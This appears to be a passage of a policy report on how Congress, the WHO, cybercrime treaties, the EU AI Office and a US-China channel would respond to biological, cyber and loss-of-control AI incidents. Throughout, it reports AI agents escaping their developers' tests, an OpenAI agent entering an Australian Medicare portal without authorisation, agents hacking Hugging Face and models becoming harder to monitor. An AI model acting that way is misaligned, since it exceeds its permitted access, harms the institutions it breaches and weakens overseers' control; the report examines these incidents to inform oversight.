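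From that day Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can hold hearings and pass bills in the House without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans there. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto any bill that passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. SAFE currently has one Republican sponsor.

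Legislation faces other obstacles besides party numbers. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. Democrats have not settled on which ideas belong in a final bill, according to an Associated Press article carried by WPXI. In that article, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the administration's March framework, which concentrates on child safety, electricity costs, intellectual property and censorship. That might win the president's signature, but the framework's main topics have little to do with AI agents that escape.

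Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill the president would find hard to veto, as members of both parties are trying to do by adding chip controls to the annual defence bill. A second serious accident could change Republican votes, and Trump could decide after the Force reports that he wants a law.

Even a successful bill could leave developers in charge for some time. If Trump signed SAFE on 1 July 2027, Commerce would get its emergency power almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later, in January 2029, when he would have less than three weeks left in office. Until then, the companies' own frameworks would govern daily work at the laboratories, subject to state law, the auditors they had hired under the accord, and any conditions a California judge imposed on OpenAI.

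## International bodies for biological, cyber and loss-of-control incidents

A virus or an AI agent that starts in the United States can harm countries that have no say in how the US government regulates its AI developers. Those countries have treaties on disease, biological weapons and cybercrime, but no treaty body is responsible for dealing with a model that escapes its developer.

### A biological attack

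Suppose the virus made by the Missouri brewery technician reaches Toronto in the third week. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, would coordinate the international response under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. Governments must tell the WHO about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, whatever its origin, and must report imported cases just as quickly. Canada would therefore have to report the virus before anyone knew that a person had made it.

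The WHO can ask a government to confirm a rumour and expect a first reply within 24 hours. Its director-general can declare an international emergency and recommend measures such as screening travellers. But the International Health Regulations have no penalties, and the WHO cannot enter a country without permission. It learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and declared an emergency on 30 January 2020.

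The United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026. The amendments, which created a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency, took effect for most other countries in September 2025. It is unclear whether the unamended regulations still bind a country that has left the WHO. In this outbreak, the WHO might get its first official report from Canada.

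The WHO's mandate does not include finding out who caused an outbreak. The **Biological Weapons Convention** of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate, only a support office of about four people. Negotiators worked for years on an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia filed such a complaint in 2022, alleging violations at American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

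The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged biological or chemical attack if a member state asks. No permanent member can veto that decision, but the experts need the host country's permission. In Syria in 2013, the team arrived almost five months after the government had asked for it, and its mandate was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. The mechanism has never led to an investigation of a biological attack.

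The American government could invite such a team to Missouri but would have little reason to, since the FBI would already have the workshop and the suspect. None of these bodies could demand the technician's chats from the AI developer or tell it to change its model. A 2004 Security Council resolution reaches private conduct indirectly by requiring every country to pass laws against terrorists acquiring such weapons, but it leaves each government to control the companies on its own territory.

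### A cyberattack

Cybercrime treaties do more to get evidence from companies, because national courts enforce them. The **Budapest Convention on Cybercrime**, which dates from 2001 and has about 80 members, including Romania and the United States, requires members to make hacking a crime and staff a contact point day and night. If the gang that cut off power in Ohio worked from Bucharest, the FBI could ask Romania to freeze the gang's data, and Romania would have to preserve it for at least 60 days while American officials prepared a formal request. Getting the data itself can take months.

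The same procedure works in the other direction. Romanian police could ask the Justice Department to get a warrant for the gang's chats with an American developer's AI model. Under the convention, the developer is mainly a source of evidence.

A gang in St Petersburg would be harder to investigate or prosecute because Russia never joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Russia instead promoted a UN convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. About 70 countries signed it in Hanoi the following October, including Russia and China but not the United States. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect and does not appear to have reached that number by December 2026. Human-rights groups and technology companies opposed it, partly because governments could use it to seek data on their critics.

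Interpol and Europol can share leads and coordinate raids, but neither can arrest a suspect or order a company to hand over its logs.

Police treaties do little when a government is behind the attack. UN members agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, including that a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful acts online. A permanent UN forum took over these discussions in 2026, but it does not investigate attacks or decide who carried them out. When China denied involvement in the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic and the victims had no neutral body to take their evidence to.

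The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI rules, detected an AI-assisted cyber campaign against its own systems on 22 October 2026, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *Еврокомиссия подтвердила киберкампанию с использованием ИИ в октябре* (2026). A spokesman said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool to find weaknesses. The Commission temporarily took several applications offline and contacted the EU's cyber-response team and its data-protection supervisor. It did not name the attackers or announce any action against the tool's developer.

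The Budapest Convention is as poorly suited to an escaped AI agent as American hacking law is, because its offence of illegal access requires intent. It also makes a company liable for poor supervision only when a human under its authority commits the crime for the company's benefit.

### Europe's regulator for escaped models

The European Commission's AI Office is the closest thing to an international regulator for loss-of-control accidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to address serious risks, including AI acting outside human control, and to report serious incidents to the office.

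The Act says that developers must report "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines, which run from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

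*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines, and Meta did not sign.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how it can escalate a case from demanding documents to testing the model, requiring corrective measures and, in serious cases, restricting the model's availability in the EU. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million.

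#### What the AI Office has asked

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding information requests. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market.

Accounts of those requests differ. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. But the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later said the August requests had gone to all the leading companies. She told Portuguese journalists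 that the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents only on 6 November (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Virkkunen said the companies had been filing reports, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). In her view, the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A reporting duty cannot fix that, because companies can only report what they have noticed.

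#### Does the Act cover a test?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official answered that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

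Scannell has the better reading for OpenAI's unreleased research model. His argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, so the phrase doesn't easily apply to an escape.

If the Commission wins this argument, the AI Office would have a say in how American companies test unreleased models, as long as those companies want European customers. If it loses, the office could still act on models already on sale, but not on models before release, which is the most dangerous stage.

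#### Staff and advisers

Enforcement also depends on having enough staff. The unit that would test models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

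A panel of 60 independent experts can, by simple majority, send the AI Office an alert that allows the office to use its powers over a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Its members include Charlotte Stix and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who proposed definitions of loss of control and now advise the regulator that would apply one.

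### Other channels for an escaped model

Several governments have AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, formed an international network of these institutes. It runs joint tests and compares methods. Since December 2025 its name has referred to measurement, evaluation and science rather than safety. The network has no power over developers, and nobody has to report an incident to it.

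The United States and China agreed on a more direct channel at a summit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

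As of 17 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the planned US-China AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

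OpenAI would have had many incidents to report under Triolo's test, but the breach of Hugging Face might not have qualified under Chan's. A low reporting threshold would produce frequent warnings but expose more about each country's models, so two rival countries will probably prefer a high one.

On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press. The briefing gave both companies, whose models had recently escaped, access to the Council that most governments seldom get. The Council can impose duties on every country, as it did in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, but both the United States and China can veto a resolution. No binding measure appears to have followed by December.

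### The Medicare portal

The clearest cross-border accident so far began in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed an Australian Medicare statistics portal without authorisation. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from government emails and text messages.

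| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | Agency confirms the flaw, tells the national signals directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
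| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises to a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of agent runs, then waited at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed the message about a day and a half later. The Australian agency rated the incident "low" in impact, and the first message to the prime minister's office came nine days after the email. The AI Safety Institute learned of the incident that day, only after a ministerial aide asked whether anyone had told it.

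During those nine days, Australian officials dealt with OpenAI directly. The timeline includes no help from a foreign government or international body. The signals directorate arranged a call with the company's security team in San Francisco. On 18 September an official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, because ministers' staff feared the company would announce the breach first.

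#### What parliament could and couldn't do

At the Sydney hearing of a joint parliamentary committee on AI, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had delayed because it wanted more facts. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A separate Senate inquiry had written to ask Altman and Amodei to attend (Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026)).

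These were invitations. An Australian committee cannot enforce a summons in California, although it can summon a witness who is in Australia. It can recommend a law but cannot fine a company, inspect its model or order it to stop testing. It also could not force OpenAI to hand over the agent's logs from the United States. The documents that revealed the delays came from the Australian government, which tabled almost 100 pages on 23 November after a senator requested them.

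Police might have had a better chance of getting the logs. Australia and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention, and a separate agreement, in force since 2024, lets Australian investigators send some orders for data directly to American communications companies. But both agreements are meant for criminal cases, and in October the government was still considering whether anyone had broken Australian law. The logs also recorded OpenAI's own agent rather than a suspect's messages.

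Services Australia also lacked a related power before the breach. It acknowledged in its plans in 2025 that it could not compel outside companies to share information about breaches involving its credentials, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome, and plans an AI safety law for 2027. Kwon's promise to warn victims sooner is useful, but until that law passes, Australia will mostly depend on OpenAI to keep it.

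### Speed, evidence and authority

| | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Loss-of-control accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | 24 hours for a government to notify the WHO | Hours to freeze data, often months to obtain it | Two to fifteen days under the EU code; no global deadline |
| **Access to evidence** | Depends on the affected country's consent | National courts can compel companies, if a crime is suspected | The AI Office can demand documents and test models; others rely on cooperation |
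| **Authority over a private company** | None | Only through national police and courts | The AI Office can order changes, restrict sales and impose fines |

The biological system is the fastest in theory, but it depends most on governments being honest. The cyber system is better at getting a developer's records, though its members generally seek them to convict someone other than the developer. The AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can act against the developer. Its power comes from control over access to the European market, and it would have the same power over a developer whose model had helped a terrorist.

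If the agent had entered an Irish health portal instead of the Australian one, and OpenAI had treated the incident as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code's five-day limit would have required a report by 17 August, 24 days before the Australian government got its email. But OpenAI might have judged a low-impact breach not serious enough to report, and the code would then have given no earlier warning. The larger difference would have come afterwards, when the AI Office could have demanded the records and fined OpenAI for an incomplete answer, though the company might have argued in court that the Act does not cover tests.

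Some governments want arrangements that go further. Virkkunen is pursuing a global AI agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees the new Democratic Congress as an opportunity to discuss one. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and a group of European campaigners, legislators and researchers has asked EU leaders to support it. Uuk reports both efforts but no agreement yet. Any such body would probably depend on national governments for information, as the WHO does, and the US government still relies largely on voluntary reports from developers.
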